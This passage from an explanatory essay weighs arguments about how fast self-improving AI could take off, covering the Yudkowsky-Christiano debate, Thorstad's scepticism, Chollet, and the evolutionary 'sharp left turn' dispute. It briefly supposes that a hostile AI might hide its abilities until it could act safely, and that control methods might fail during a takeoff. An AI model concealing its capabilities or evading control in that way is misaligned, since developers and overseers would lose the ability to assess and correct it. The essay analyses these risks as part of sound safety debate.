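Yudkowsky went through *Takeoff speeds* passage by passage in September 2021, before he and Christiano argued directly. He accepted that every powerful system has precursors but denied that their effects must be comparable to its own. He argued that an hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it almost could, but it was useless as a source of power. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95 per cent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. He also pointed to chimpanzees, which have most of humans' biological equipment but far less effect on the world. Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for technology, whereas AI developers will be trying to make their systems useful.

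Yudkowsky had other reasons to expect weaker AIs to have little effect on economic statistics. He thought governments would be slow to let people use them. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves almost no time if approval takes years. He suggested that a company might have the technology for a true self-driving car and destroy the world with it before regulators let anyone sell the car. An AI with hostile aims might also hide its abilities until it could act without risk to itself. He expected world output to keep growing by about 5 per cent a year until AI suddenly killed everyone.

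The point about regulation is a good objection to Christiano's economic test. It is a much weaker objection to his claim about self-improvement, because an AI company generally doesn't need a regulator's permission to use its own model to write code or run experiments. Christiano also doubted that every country would block useful applications, and listed factories, solar panels, robots and mining equipment among the things AI could improve.

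His main reply was about the moment when AI overtakes people at AI research. Suppose that human researchers contribute 100 units of progress a year and AI contributes 10, with AI's contribution doubling annually. The yearly totals are 110, 120, 140, 180, 260 and 420. AI overtakes the humans between the fourth year and the fifth, when its contribution is still doubling only once a year. By then, total progress has been visibly speeding up for several years. A comment under *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* adds that people and AI produce more together than they would separately, which should slow the takeoff further because weak systems become useful earlier and full automation adds less when it comes.

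Christiano extended this to the most extreme scenario, arguing that if some system could improve itself into a superintelligence in a day, then years earlier there was a system that could do it in a month, and that one would have gone first. The argument assumes that weaker systems improve themselves more slowly. If they instead improve a little and then stop, the earlier system never takes off and the argument fails. Yudkowsky thought that a very small change could be enough to switch a feedback loop from stopping early to continuing.

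AI could reach the threshold where each gain leads to another at least as large, but self-improvement would already have large effects close to that threshold. If each gain leads to another half its size, the total is twice the first gain. If each is 90 per cent of the one before, the total is ten times the first, and at 99 per cent it is a hundred times. Developers would therefore notice AI multiplying the value of their own discoveries before it could improve without limit. How much warning they get depends on how quickly they move from 50 per cent to 99. Christiano expected that to take years. Yudkowsky thought that mediocre self-improvement might come only a month, or even an hour, before great self-improvement.

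Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about competition. Christiano thought systems such as AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, jumped ahead because a large laboratory had entered a field where individual programmers had done much of the work. He expected trillions of dollars to go into AI before a takeoff, leaving few easy improvements for a newcomer to find. Yudkowsky replied that a well-funded field can still neglect the idea that turns out to matter. Plenty of money went into transport before the Wright brothers flew, but hardly any went into aeroplanes like theirs. The same could happen in AI, though an obscure project would lack the computing power to run millions of automated researchers.

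On self-improvement, events since 2021 have favoured Christiano. He predicted poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, and a significant effect on the speed of programming well before any takeoff. Today's agents, which already do part of the work of AI research, came after many intermediate models. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who had said he would have no right to feel very surprised if coding assistants stagnated for five years or if they leapt ahead in two. But it gives his view little support either, because that view allows almost anything to happen before takeoff. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* concluded that AI had already begun to contribute to AI research, and that anyone who expects a sudden jump after such a long period of gradual progress needs specific evidence for it. At the time, forecasters on Metaculus gave Christiano's economic prediction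 a 69 per cent chance of coming true, about 4 points lower than before the debate.

### What the gradual view concedes

Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about a third, according to the same essay. He agreed that AI would speed up AI research and that this would lead to runaway growth. He said his main disagreement with the fast view was about what happens before superintelligence. He suggested to Yudkowsky that after AI had doubled the speed of the whole field, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If the pattern continued, the takeoff would be fast in calendar time, but it would follow a long period of visible progress.

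He also said he would expect a sudden takeoff if people refused to use AI for AI research, or couldn't for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then suddenly started. The field would then skip the period of slow acceleration. The gradual view therefore relies on developers using each improvement soon after it becomes available.

One could argue that the choice between the gradual and fast takeoff views matters less than the attention it gets suggests. AI that improves steadily, without an explosion, may still surpass people in most fields within a fairly small number of years, which is a good reason not to treat a gradual takeoff as safe. If some level of ability does set off an explosion, halving the pace of progress only doubles the wait, but the extra time is valuable. Developers who take four years instead of two to reach the dangerous level have two more years to study systems slightly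 below it and to persuade governments to act, although this would help less if those systems were hiding what they could do.

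## The view that self-improvement would fall short of superintelligence

People can doubt that self-improvement would run away and still expect machines to surpass people. In 2016 the computer scientist Toby Walsh gave six arguments against expecting a "singularity", a term that often means an intelligence explosion and the break in history that follows it. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) points out that Walsh denied only that superhuman AI had to lead to runaway growth, not that AI would become superhuman. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, makes a detailed philosophical case for the same doubt.

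### The singularity hypothesis

Thorstad specifies a quantity, how fast it grows and where the growth ends. The quantity is the general intelligence of self-improving AI agents. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may come close to the human level. His objections therefore concern the step from AGI to superintelligence.

An intelligence explosion requires accelerating growth. A growth rate usually means the percentage change per year, which stays constant in exponential growth, so exponential growth qualifies only if the rate is measured in absolute terms. Thorstad allows either measure but notes that exponential growth is often too slow for an explosion. At 2 per cent a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years, and even with a doubling every two years it takes 20. Most advocates have therefore assumed hyperbolic growth,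 which reaches infinity in finite time. In Bostrom's 18-month example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months.

The acceleration also has to last. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 extended the trend to an infinite population in 2026. Growth has slowed instead, and Thorstad cites a projection that the population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Predicting when growth will level off is hard. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), Theodore Modis, a critic of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, fitted an S-curve to the growth of complexity in the universe and concluded that the rate should have peaked around 1990.

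The end point in Thorstad's hypothesis is a break in history, after which machines several orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person control what happens to humanity. This is very demanding, since a system could be superintelligent without being a thousand times as intelligent as anyone, if such a number means anything. Even if the hypothesis were refuted, an AGI might still improve itself into a more modest superintelligence.

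### Why growth might slow down

Thorstad's first reason for doubt is the size of the claim. He calls a claim extraordinary if it has a low prior probability, meaning that it is unlikely before we look at the evidence for it. Such a claim needs strong evidence, and it isn't enough to show that an explosion is physically possible or that a few considerations favour it. I find this hard to dispute as a principle, but

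 growth by several orders of magnitude is not unusual in computing. By Thorstad's own figures, the number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, an increase of more than seven orders of magnitude. An explosion would be extraordinary because the growth would have to keep accelerating, and because it would be growth in something as broad as general intelligence.

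Thorstad's second reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. He argues that putting AI systems in charge wouldn't change this, because the difficulty lies in the problem, not the researcher. Even a small effect would compound over many rounds. If each round of improvement took 5 per cent more effort than the last, the hundredth would take about 125 times as much as the first. But the effort available would grow too, and the outcome depends on whether it grows faster than the effort required. Thorstad also concedes that the effect may not matter much for research that goes only slightly beyond current knowledge, and the distance from AGI to a modest superintelligence might be that short.

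The third reason is bottlenecks. If AI can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast. This ceiling rules out Bostrom's curve, but it is less of a problem for the fast takeoff view as a whole, because AI research at ten times its present speed would fit a decade of progress into a year.

The fourth reason is that physical constraints, such as energy shortages and the size of atoms, eventually limit growth. Nobody disputes this, but these constraints would prevent superintelligence only if they stopped growth before AI reached that level.

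### Computing power and the choice of scale

In his fifth and most original argument, Thorstad claims that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites a 2022 study in which Neil Thompson and colleagues examined chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In all five, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. If intelligence had grown in proportion to the number of transistors, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in 50 years, which few people would accept. Thorstad invites anyone who disagrees to propose a measure of performance that shows consistent exponential growth, and writes that nobody has offered a plausible one.

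For chess and Go, such a measure already exists. Researchers rate players of both games with Elo scores, and Ord points out that an Elo score is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength. On that more basic measure, if one player is ten times as strong as another, the odds of winning are ten to one. In the standard Elo formula, a lead of D points gives odds of

odds = 10^(D/400)

so every 400 points multiply the odds by ten. Leaving draws aside, a program that gains 400 points every few years against a fixed opponent progresses as follows:

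| Elo lead | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The same progress is linear in the first column and exponential in the second, and it has almost stopped in the third. Ord concludes that it is unclear whether progress in chess is best described as linear or exponential. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* reports that Walsh had used the same point against an intelligence explosion, so the choice of scale can't settle the dispute either way.

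Part of Thorstad's point still holds after the change of scale. In the Elo formula, a gain of about 120 points doubles the odds of winning. If doubling the computing power adds fewer points than that, strength grows more slowly than computing power, even when it is measured by those odds. At 60 points per doubling, for example, a program would need four times the computing power to double its odds. Thorstad is also right that advocates have to say what they mean by intelligence and why more of it would bring a proportionate increase in the ability to design AI. An exponential rise in the odds of winning at chess doesn't show that it would.

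For self-improvement, the useful measure of a new system is how much it speeds up AI research. If the system makes research twice as fast, it hardly matters whether its score on some test rose by 2 per cent or 200. We can learn little about this from Thorstad's evidence, since none of the five tasks is AI research. His evidence also concerns the computing power used on a single problem, whereas an AI company could use extra computing power to run more AI researchers.

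Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025), in *Rebooting the singularity*, take this second approach. They assume by default that the number of automated researchers rises in proportion to effective computing power, which grows with better software as well as more hardware. Kirk-Giannini, a philosopher at Rutgers University, shared the paper on an online forum, where a commenter objected that language models need exponentially more computing power for linear gains in accuracy, and that two copies of one model are not like two researchers with different training and ideas. Kirk-Giannini answered that copies would work on many tasks in parallel instead of trying to be more accurate on one. He also argued that if a company could duplicate a talented researcher, the copies would start with the same ideas but could retrain and develop new ones, while a company that kept hiring would have to settle for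 weaker and weaker candidates.

The commenter accepted that a few copies of Ava would be about as useful as that many researchers, but thought a whole company of them would share her blind spots. Both points seem right. Copies would be nearly as good as new staff for writing code and running experiments, which involve plenty of separate tasks. They would be less useful for finding ideas that Ava would never have had, and an intelligence explosion might need such ideas.

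Ord shows that if a quantity grows without limit by a certain date, so does its logarithm. The choice between these two scales therefore does not affect whether growth would reach infinity in finite time, though it may affect whether growth is faster than exponential.

This no longer holds if one of the scales has a maximum. Ord's example is a system whose average time between failures rises to infinity, which on a scale of reliability means only that it has reached 100 per cent. He makes a similar point about METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks AI systems can complete by how long those tasks take a person. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in METR's tests, and a system could achieve this while lacking creativity or the ability to keep learning. Unlimited gains in efficiency could also leave a system below human level in fields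 where no program can check its answers. An intelligence explosion could therefore continue without limit on one measure and still not produce a general superintelligence.

### Objections to Chalmers and Bostrom

Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. Sceptics can accept that design ability had large returns then and still expect the returns to shrink later.

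He also thinks that Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design intelligent systems. Many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but couldn't have done his work. Chalmers could restate the argument in terms of design ability alone, since he requires only one ability that helps to produce more of itself. But then he would have to show that Turing's machines could design anything, which is doubtful, and that the gap in design ability between Turing and an average person was small. If we judge design ability by what people design, the gap was enormous, and the example no longer shows a small difference having a large effect.

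Thorstad argues against Bostrom by examining five reasons to expect recalcitrance, the difficulty of further improvement, to stay low. Three of them describe plausible improvements. Engineers could simplify the first emulation of a human brain, give a system far more to read, or run it on better hardware. Thorstad accepts this but sees no reason to think that such improvements would be large and lasting enough to produce a superintelligence. He notes that the text of the entire Library of Congress is already part of humanity's knowledge and has helped us only to a limited extent. Later events support him on this example, since training language models on much of the internet did not make them superintelligent.

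Thorstad thinks the other two reasons, both about sudden software insights, come close to restating the hypothesis, because they describe how an explosion could begin without giving evidence that it would.

His last objection is to Bostrom's use of history. Because hardware progress took more and more effort and intelligence did not keep pace with it, Thorstad concludes that recalcitrance has been rising, not falling. The effect on Bostrom's equation is dramatic. Suppose that the system supplies all the effort, in proportion to its intelligence, and that recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, so that O = cI and R = kI. Then

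dI/dt = O/R = c/k

and intelligence grows by the same amount every year. If the first doubling takes one year, the second takes two and the tenth takes 512.

Even in this pessimistic case, growth has no ceiling. Ord notes that diminishing returns alone can't halt growth in the standard economic models, although growth can halt in models with other forms of equation. An argument from diminishing returns therefore shows at most that superintelligence would take a long time. To show that self-improvement would never reach it, a sceptic would have to establish a limit that falls short of superintelligence.

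### Intelligence and its surroundings

The AI researcher François Chollet proposed a different kind of limit in a 2017 essay. He argued that intelligence depends on situation, because a brain works only as part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. A human brain in an octopus's body, for example, might not survive for long. Most of what people can do also depends on things outside their heads, such as language, books and tools. If so, improving the brain alone would soon stop helping, because the rest of the system would hold it back. Chollet added that no individual has ever designed something more intelligent than themselves. In his view, civilisation as a whole develops such technology, and does so slowly.

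Yudkowsky replied later that year. He accepted that a mind needs an environment but denied that this makes the quality of the mind unimportant. Human brains are much more general than those of chimpanzees, and people have used them to do things evolution never prepared them for, such as travelling to the Moon. A chimpanzee raised in a human home has much the same surroundings as a child, yet it never learns to read. Both the brain and the environment can limit what a creature achieves, so we have to ask which would limit an AGI.

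An AGI at an AI company would start with most of what Chollet says an isolated brain lacks: humanity's written knowledge, software tools, millions of copies of itself to work with and a laboratory for testing ideas. His argument, though strong against an AI working in isolation, is therefore much weaker against a large automated research organisation. It keeps some force where the surroundings respond slowly, as in a clinical trial, which a better mind can't finish sooner by thinking alone.

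The University of Sydney's *Experts say we are not yet in the AI singularity* (2026) similarly argues that people learn continuously by acting in the world, while an AI model has no body or needs and is a static mathematical object between prompts. It concludes that people and machines are not climbing a single ladder of intelligence, which is a good reason to distrust any single number for intelligence. But agents now run code, see what happens and try again, and developers can use the results to train the next model. Models can therefore learn from the results of actions without having a body, and that may be enough for them to improve at AI research.

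Chollet later defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Thorstad suggests this definition as one way to make the singularity hypothesis precise, and Ord describes it as measuring ability per unit of input, such as data or computing power. By this definition, an AI that worked out how to learn the same skills from a tenth of the data would have become more intelligent, but a model that became more capable only because its developers spent ten times as much on training would not.

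### A shorter burst of progress

Some philosophers accept much of the criticism but think the most important possibility remains. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, an unsigned abstract from the AI & Humanity Lab, concludes that the most extreme takeoff scenarios are highly improbable. But it describes as credible the possibility that recursive self-improvement could quickly change the abilities of AI models enough to matter for safety.

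Kirk-Giannini and Davidson reach a similar conclusion by separating a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. They argue that the weak version has much better arguments behind it and faces less compelling objections, yet is nearly as worrying for AI safety. They also defend the strong version, using evidence about past progress in machine learning. Their general statement of the hypothesis requires only a period of rapid technological progress once AI can contribute to AI research, not machines that are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

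Thorstad thinks that giving up the strong hypothesis makes it harder to argue that one system would take control of the world, because if powerful AI emerges slowly, rival projects have time to compete and society has time to react. If AI is also less powerful, anyone who predicts human extinction has to explain how AI could cause it. He points out that even deliberately using every existing nuclear weapon would probably fall far short of an existential catastrophe. And if the danger is distant, safety work on today's systems may be of little use by the time it arrives.

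Suppose AI research ran at ten times its normal speed for six months and then slowed down again. Five years of progress would arrive in half a year, leaving governments and rival companies little time to respond. Thorstad's point about time would then be much weaker. His point about power would remain, because five years of progress might produce a superintelligence or only a better AGI.

### Unproven or false

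In the abstract of his working paper *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) called the hypothesis's growth assumptions "implausible". The abstract of the later published paper, which has the same title, calls them "undersupported", and that word fits his arguments better. He writes that his reasons for doubt don't show that the hypothesis is physically impossible, but place a burden of proof on its advocates that Chalmers and Bostrom have not met.

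Thorstad sometimes goes further in the published paper, writing that the falsity of the hypothesis "should be uncontroversial". His five reasons don't establish that, but they do support low confidence in the hypothesis if its prior probability is low. Someone who starts at 1 per cent, and then finds evidence that is ten times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, should end up at about 9 per cent. The hypothesis would still probably be false, but few people would ignore a 9 per cent chance of something so important. Someone who starts at 20 per cent should end up above 70 per cent on the same evidence. Thorstad gives reasons for starting low, but they apply most strongly to his demanding version of the hypothesis and much less to a limited burst of progress.

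At the end of 2025, sceptics could add that no AI system had shown sustained self-improvement. This was still true in September 2026, although Chan and colleagues thought the newest systems were probably nearing the threshold for an explosion. The lack of an example is not strong evidence against the fast view, which also predicts that self-improvement will not sustain itself until AI can do most AI research. The evidence would be much stronger if a company had automated nearly all of its research and still saw each round of improvement bring less than the one before.

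## What human evolution shows about fast takeoff

Advocates of a fast takeoff have often pointed to human evolution. Chimpanzees and humans are close relatives with similar brains, but humans have transformed the planet while chimpanzees live in shrinking forests. They argue that if a modest change to a primate brain could make that much difference, a modest improvement to an AGI might produce something as far beyond people as people are beyond chimpanzees.

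### How to test an analogy

An argument from analogy infers that, because two cases are alike in some ways, one case (the target) also has a further feature of the other (the source). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives the example of Thomas Reid, who argued in 1785 that other planets might be inhabited. Like the Earth, they orbit the Sun, get light from it and turn on an axis, and several have moons. But Reid hadn't shown that any of these similarities had much to do with why the Earth has life.

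In 1966, the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed three requirements for a good argument by analogy. The two cases must share observable features, those features must be causally connected in the first case to the feature being inferred in the second, and the cases must not be known to differ in anything essential to that connection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this too strict. In 1749, for instance, Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, and predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too. His argument was good even though he knew of no causal link between those twelve properties and attraction to pointed rods.

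Paul Bartha's 2010 account is looser. It requires a clear connection in the source between the shared features and the feature carried over, but the connection need not be causal. It also requires that no critical difference prevent the same connection from holding in the target.

On either account, counting similarities isn't enough. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars today is more like Antarctica than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago was, but the ancient planet was probably a better home for life, because freezing temperatures make it harder for life to survive. To judge the analogy with human evolution, we therefore have to ask what made humans so powerful and whether anything in AI development works the same way.

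### The argument from chimpanzees

The evolutionary argument has five steps:

1. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated recently.
2. Their brains still differ only modestly in size and design.
3. Their power over the world differs enormously.
4. So a small change in a mind can have a very large effect.
5. So a small improvement in an AI could have a very large effect too.

The biology supports the first three steps fairly well. The two lineages separated roughly six or seven million years ago, which is about 1 per cent of the time that animals have existed. The differences since then look like this, in round numbers:

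| | Chimpanzee | Human | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain volume | 400 cm³ | 1,350 cm³ | 3.4 |
| Neurons in the whole brain | 28 billion | 86 billion | 3.1 |
| Neurons in the cerebral cortex | 6 billion | 16 billion | 2.7 |
| Living individuals | under 300,000 | over 8 billion | over 25,000 |

The figure of 86 billion neurons comes from the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues, who dissolved brain tissue into an even suspension and counted the cell nuclei in samples of it. *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009) concludes that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, with about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size. Rodent brains scale differently, and one with 86 billion neurons would weigh about 35 kilograms.

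This finding supports the argument in one way, because it suggests that more of the same material was enough, or nearly enough, to produce a human mind. It gives less support to the idea that humans acquired an entirely new component. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes a cautious version of that idea from Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2008 that the gap between humans and chimpanzees "lightly suggests" a critical threshold in general intelligence, like "a machine that becomes far more powerful once the last gear is added". A threshold could still exist if scaling up an old design eventually makes a new activity possible, such as full language.

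The number of neurons can't be the whole explanation either. An African elephant has about three times as many as a person, though nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, a region heavily involved in controlling movement. Neanderthals had brains about as large as ours and never built cities. The fourth step is right that a small biological difference contributed to an enormous effect, but it doesn't establish what else contributed, and the fifth step depends on what those other causes were.

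### What natural selection favoured

Christiano accepted that if natural selection had been working mainly on technological ability all along, human evolution would suggest that tripling an AI's computing power and adjusting it slightly could radically expand what it can do. That would undermine his case for gradual progress. But being good at science doesn't help a chimpanzee have more offspring, so natural selection could leave simple improvements in technological ability unused for millions of years, until our ancestors' way of life started to reward them. Christiano expected AI developers to find such improvements one by one.

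*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* compares the evolution of human intelligence to powered flight, which advanced suddenly after a long period when few people worked on it. On this account, intelligence grew quickly but continuously once natural selection began to favour it.

The objection is plausible but hard to verify, because we can't learn from fossils which abilities helped our ancestors to reproduce. Brains in the human lineage grew for more than two million years, so larger brains must have had some advantage, but it may have been in social competition as much as in using tools. We also can't assume that AI developers always train for the abilities they want. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, and much of the model's usefulness is a by-product. An ability that developers don't know how to train could lag for years, then improve abruptly when someone finds a method.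 Still, AI companies constantly test their models on programming and research, so they are much less likely than natural selection to miss an easy improvement in those abilities.

Christiano's objection weakens the case for a sudden jump, but the same essay points out that it also makes AGI itself look easier to build. If natural selection favoured general intelligence only briefly and still produced people, then greater intelligence takes less effort to produce than we would think if we assumed that selection had favoured it throughout.

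### Accumulated culture

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), attributes most of humanity's power to culture, meaning the tools, skills and knowledge that people pass on and add to over generations. One of his examples is the Burke and Wills expedition, whose leaders died in the Australian interior in 1861. They had been eating nardoo, a fern that local Aboriginal people lived on, but they didn't know all the steps needed to remove its poison. Their brains were as good as anyone's, but they lacked knowledge that the local people had built up over generations.

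Henrich also draws on a 2007 experiment in which Esther Herrmann and her colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees and 105 children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems involving space, quantities and causes, but were far better at learning a solution by watching somebody else.

The timing also supports Henrich's view. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and people began farming about 12,000 years ago. For the first 96 per cent of human history, people with brains much like ours lived by hunting and gathering. Almost all of the growth in human power since then happened without any notable change in the brain.

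If Henrich is right, humans gained power over the world because they had both capable brains and a large stock of knowledge, and slightly better brains alone would have done little. Some people conclude that AI can't repeat the human leap, because culture already exists and an AI would only be joining it. *A central AI alignment problem* (Soares, 2022) lists this among the standard replies to its own argument.

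One answer is that the biological difference was still necessary. A chimpanzee can't make much use of human culture no matter how people raise it, so a fairly small change in the brain made it possible to accumulate knowledge. Another answer is that AI systems may be able to accumulate and share knowledge much faster than people can. A person needs about two decades to learn what a modern adult knows, whereas a copy of an AI model starts with everything the original learned. Culture explains why human power took so long to grow, but it isn't a reason to think a society of AIs would take as long.

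### The sharp left turn

Soares, a researcher at MIRI, used the human case to predict what he called a "sharp left turn". He expects some team's AI to eventually start working well far outside its training conditions, and to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the world more or less by itself. He also expects the methods that kept the AI under control to fail at the same time.

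His evidence is that humans landed on the Moon even though natural selection had never favoured skill at rocket engineering. Abilities that had evolved for other purposes also worked for building rockets. He adds that graphs of the top speed, altitude or cargo capacity animals have achieved over time would bend sharply upwards when humans began building machines.

The best-known reply is Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). In most species, what an animal learns during its life is lost when it dies. Only its genes carry over, and natural selection changes those very slowly. Humans also pass on what they learn by teaching their children. Pope calculates that if a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one. Even if only a ten-thousandth of what people learn survives in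 culture, culture still advances roughly 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

The number is very rough because it treats one update in a brain as equivalent to a whole generation of natural selection. Pope thinks the brain's update is probably more informative, but nobody has measured this. His qualitative point, that almost all animal learning was lost until humans began to keep some of it, doesn't depend on the exact figure.

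Pope argues that AI development has no comparable waste to eliminate. Developers spend most of their computing power training a single large model, which learns from what people have already written down, rather than training billions of models, deleting them all and making one small adjustment to the design. They train each new model from scratch, but leading models have used so much more computing power than their predecessors that reusing the old effort would add little. If each model uses ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together used only a ninth as much as the newest. Recovering that ninth would be a far smaller gain than the 100,000-fold gain Pope estimates for culture.

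Pope concludes that we should stop using evolution to forecast AI progress, because the cause of the human takeoff is absent from AI. He compares evolution to a company whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other car makers may have to worry about fuel tank fires, but they can't learn anything about them from that company.

*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* argues that this goes too far, because the same standard would rule out most forecasts based on past cases. Bartha's test supports Pope on the narrower point. If the human leap came from keeping learning that had previously been lost between generations, and AI has no such lost learning to recover, the leap gives us no reason to expect an AI to repeat it. But this holds only if Pope has identified the cause correctly, and other animals also pass on some of what they learn. Young chimpanzees,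 for example, learn to crack nuts by watching their mothers. Animals were therefore passing on learning long before humans existed, and something more is needed to explain why human knowledge began to accumulate.

*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a 2025 review of the dispute, suggests that for knowledge to grow without limit, people have to come up with ideas, pass them on, select the ones that work, and build on those. The review accepts Pope's point that language models are good at absorbing ideas, but argues that he leaves out the selecting and the building. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics. The models available when the review appeared could notice a mistake during a conversation, but they had no reliable way to remove it from their permanent knowledge. The reviewer thinks that if AI systems acquired the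 full process in every field, they could go as far beyond present knowledge as we have gone beyond ancient Egypt.

That gap has narrowed, now that agents can save notes and skills for later and learn from their successful attempts. But most of the self-improvement loops that Zhang and colleagues surveyed still levelled off quickly, so the process doesn't yet look open-ended. AI could therefore still go through a change like the beginning of culture, though Pope is probably right that the jump would be smaller. The reviewer guesses that the change would happen more gradually than in a single training run, perhaps over a couple of years.

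Pope doesn't rule out a fast takeoff. He thinks AI progress could speed up suddenly around the time AI contributes more to AI research than people do, or if AI systems began to collect their own training data, for instance by running and analysing biological experiments much faster than human scientists can. He expects either process to be less abrupt than the human leap and easier to study beforehand. The review objects that the amount of new data is a poor measure of how fast an AI could learn, because some scientists learn far more than others from the same measurements, and much published data has not yet been analysed well.

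### A method that stayed the same

Natural selection produced the human brain the same way it produced every other brain, by keeping random variations that helped animals reproduce. This process did not improve as animals became more intelligent. In Good's argument, by contrast, each new machine designs the next.

Yudkowsky used this difference to argue for a fast takeoff. He described evolution improving brains, and people improving technology, as cases with a "roughly-constant underlying optimizer", and argued that we should expect something far more dramatic when the thing being improved also does the improving. Sceptics can use the same difference to reject the comparison, since a process without that feedback can't show what the feedback would do. The sceptics have the stronger argument, because Yudkowsky's prediction must rest on his reasoning about feedback, not on the history of evolution.

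Soares and Pope agree on the facts of human evolution but draw different conclusions from them. Soares notes that people outstrip every other animal even though they lack the understanding and control of their own minds that recursive self-improvement would require. He concludes that a sharp left turn doesn't require self-improvement. Pope concludes that AI speeding up AI research is a different process from the human leap, so we should use evidence about AI to predict how it will go.

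Culture is a partial exception. Writing, schools and the scientific method made people better at learning and discovering, which helped them invent further methods, but they did this with the brains they already had. The review of the sharp left turn dispute illustrates this with a story about a designer, "Ev", who creates the human brain, leaves it running in Africa 100,000 years ago and returns in 2025. She finds people doing things she never imagined, although her design has hardly changed. A company that trained an AGI and left it to work might be just as surprised, even if the AGI never altered its own design.

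### The village idiot and Einstein

In a related argument, which Bostrom repeated in his 2014 book, Yudkowsky suggests that most people imagine a scale of intelligence with the village idiot near one end and Albert Einstein near the other. An AI would climb this scale slowly, and everyone would have time to notice as it passed the average person. Yudkowsky draws a much longer scale that includes mice and chimpanzees. It places the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side and continues far beyond them. An AI that took years to get from mouse to chimpanzee might then pass from village idiot to Einstein almost at once.

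The picture has some basis in biology. Any two people have brains with the same general plan and roughly similar numbers of neurons, so the difference between them is small compared with the difference between either and a chimpanzee. The picture also corrects the mistake of treating the best human as a natural maximum. Human brains are limited by the energy the body can supply and by the size of the birth canal, and neither limit applies to a data centre.

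The distances on the scale are much harder to justify, because they depend on what we measure. If we measure contributions to physics, Einstein is far above the average person, who scores zero, the same as a chimpanzee. To forecast takeoff, we need to know how much more research and computing power it would take to get an AI from an ordinary person's level to Einstein's. We can't learn this by comparing human brains, because AI developers don't start with a human brain and make the small changes that distinguish one person from another.

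AI systems also improve unevenly across fields. The models that outscored experts with doctorates in 2025 still made mistakes that few people would. Such a system is ahead of Einstein in some respects and behind the village idiot in others. It would cross the human range at different times in different fields, so the whole process could take years even if each crossing were quick. In chess alone, computers took about three decades to go from beating amateurs in tournaments to beating the world champion.

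### Size, speed and self-improvement

Human evolution supports the claim that changes in the brain can have unexpectedly large effects. A roughly threefold increase in neurons, along with whatever changes in the brain allowed knowledge to accumulate, contributed to a larger difference in power than anyone would have predicted from brain measurements. It would therefore be unwise to assume that an AI somewhat more capable than people would be only somewhat more powerful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that an analogy can show that an idea deserves to be taken seriously without making it probable to any particular degree. The analogy with human evolution does this, but it can't do much more because it relies on a single case whose causes are still disputed.

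Human evolution provides almost no evidence about how fast an AI takeoff would be. The human leap was sudden only by the standards of evolution, and its equivalent in calendar time for AI depends on the starting points we choose. The leap took six million years, which is 1 per cent of the history of animals, and 1 per cent of the 14 years since AlexNet's victory in 2012 is about seven weeks. If we count instead from the first mammals, some 200 million years ago, and from the beginnings of AI research in 1956, the equivalent is about two years. Biology gives no reason to prefer either conversion.

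Human evolution offers no direct evidence for or against an AI improving itself. Natural selection never improved its own method, and people became powerful without redesigning their brains. An AI might likewise become far more capable than people through learning alone. But the claim that an AGI would design a better AGI, which would then design a better one still, needs evidence from elsewhere.

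## Comparisons with chain reactions, games, software and economic growth

People seeking a closer precedent for self-improving AI than human evolution have looked to processes whose output becomes their input. Advocates of a fast takeoff tend to cite nuclear chain reactions and programs that mastered Go in days, while sceptics prefer compilers and the history of science.

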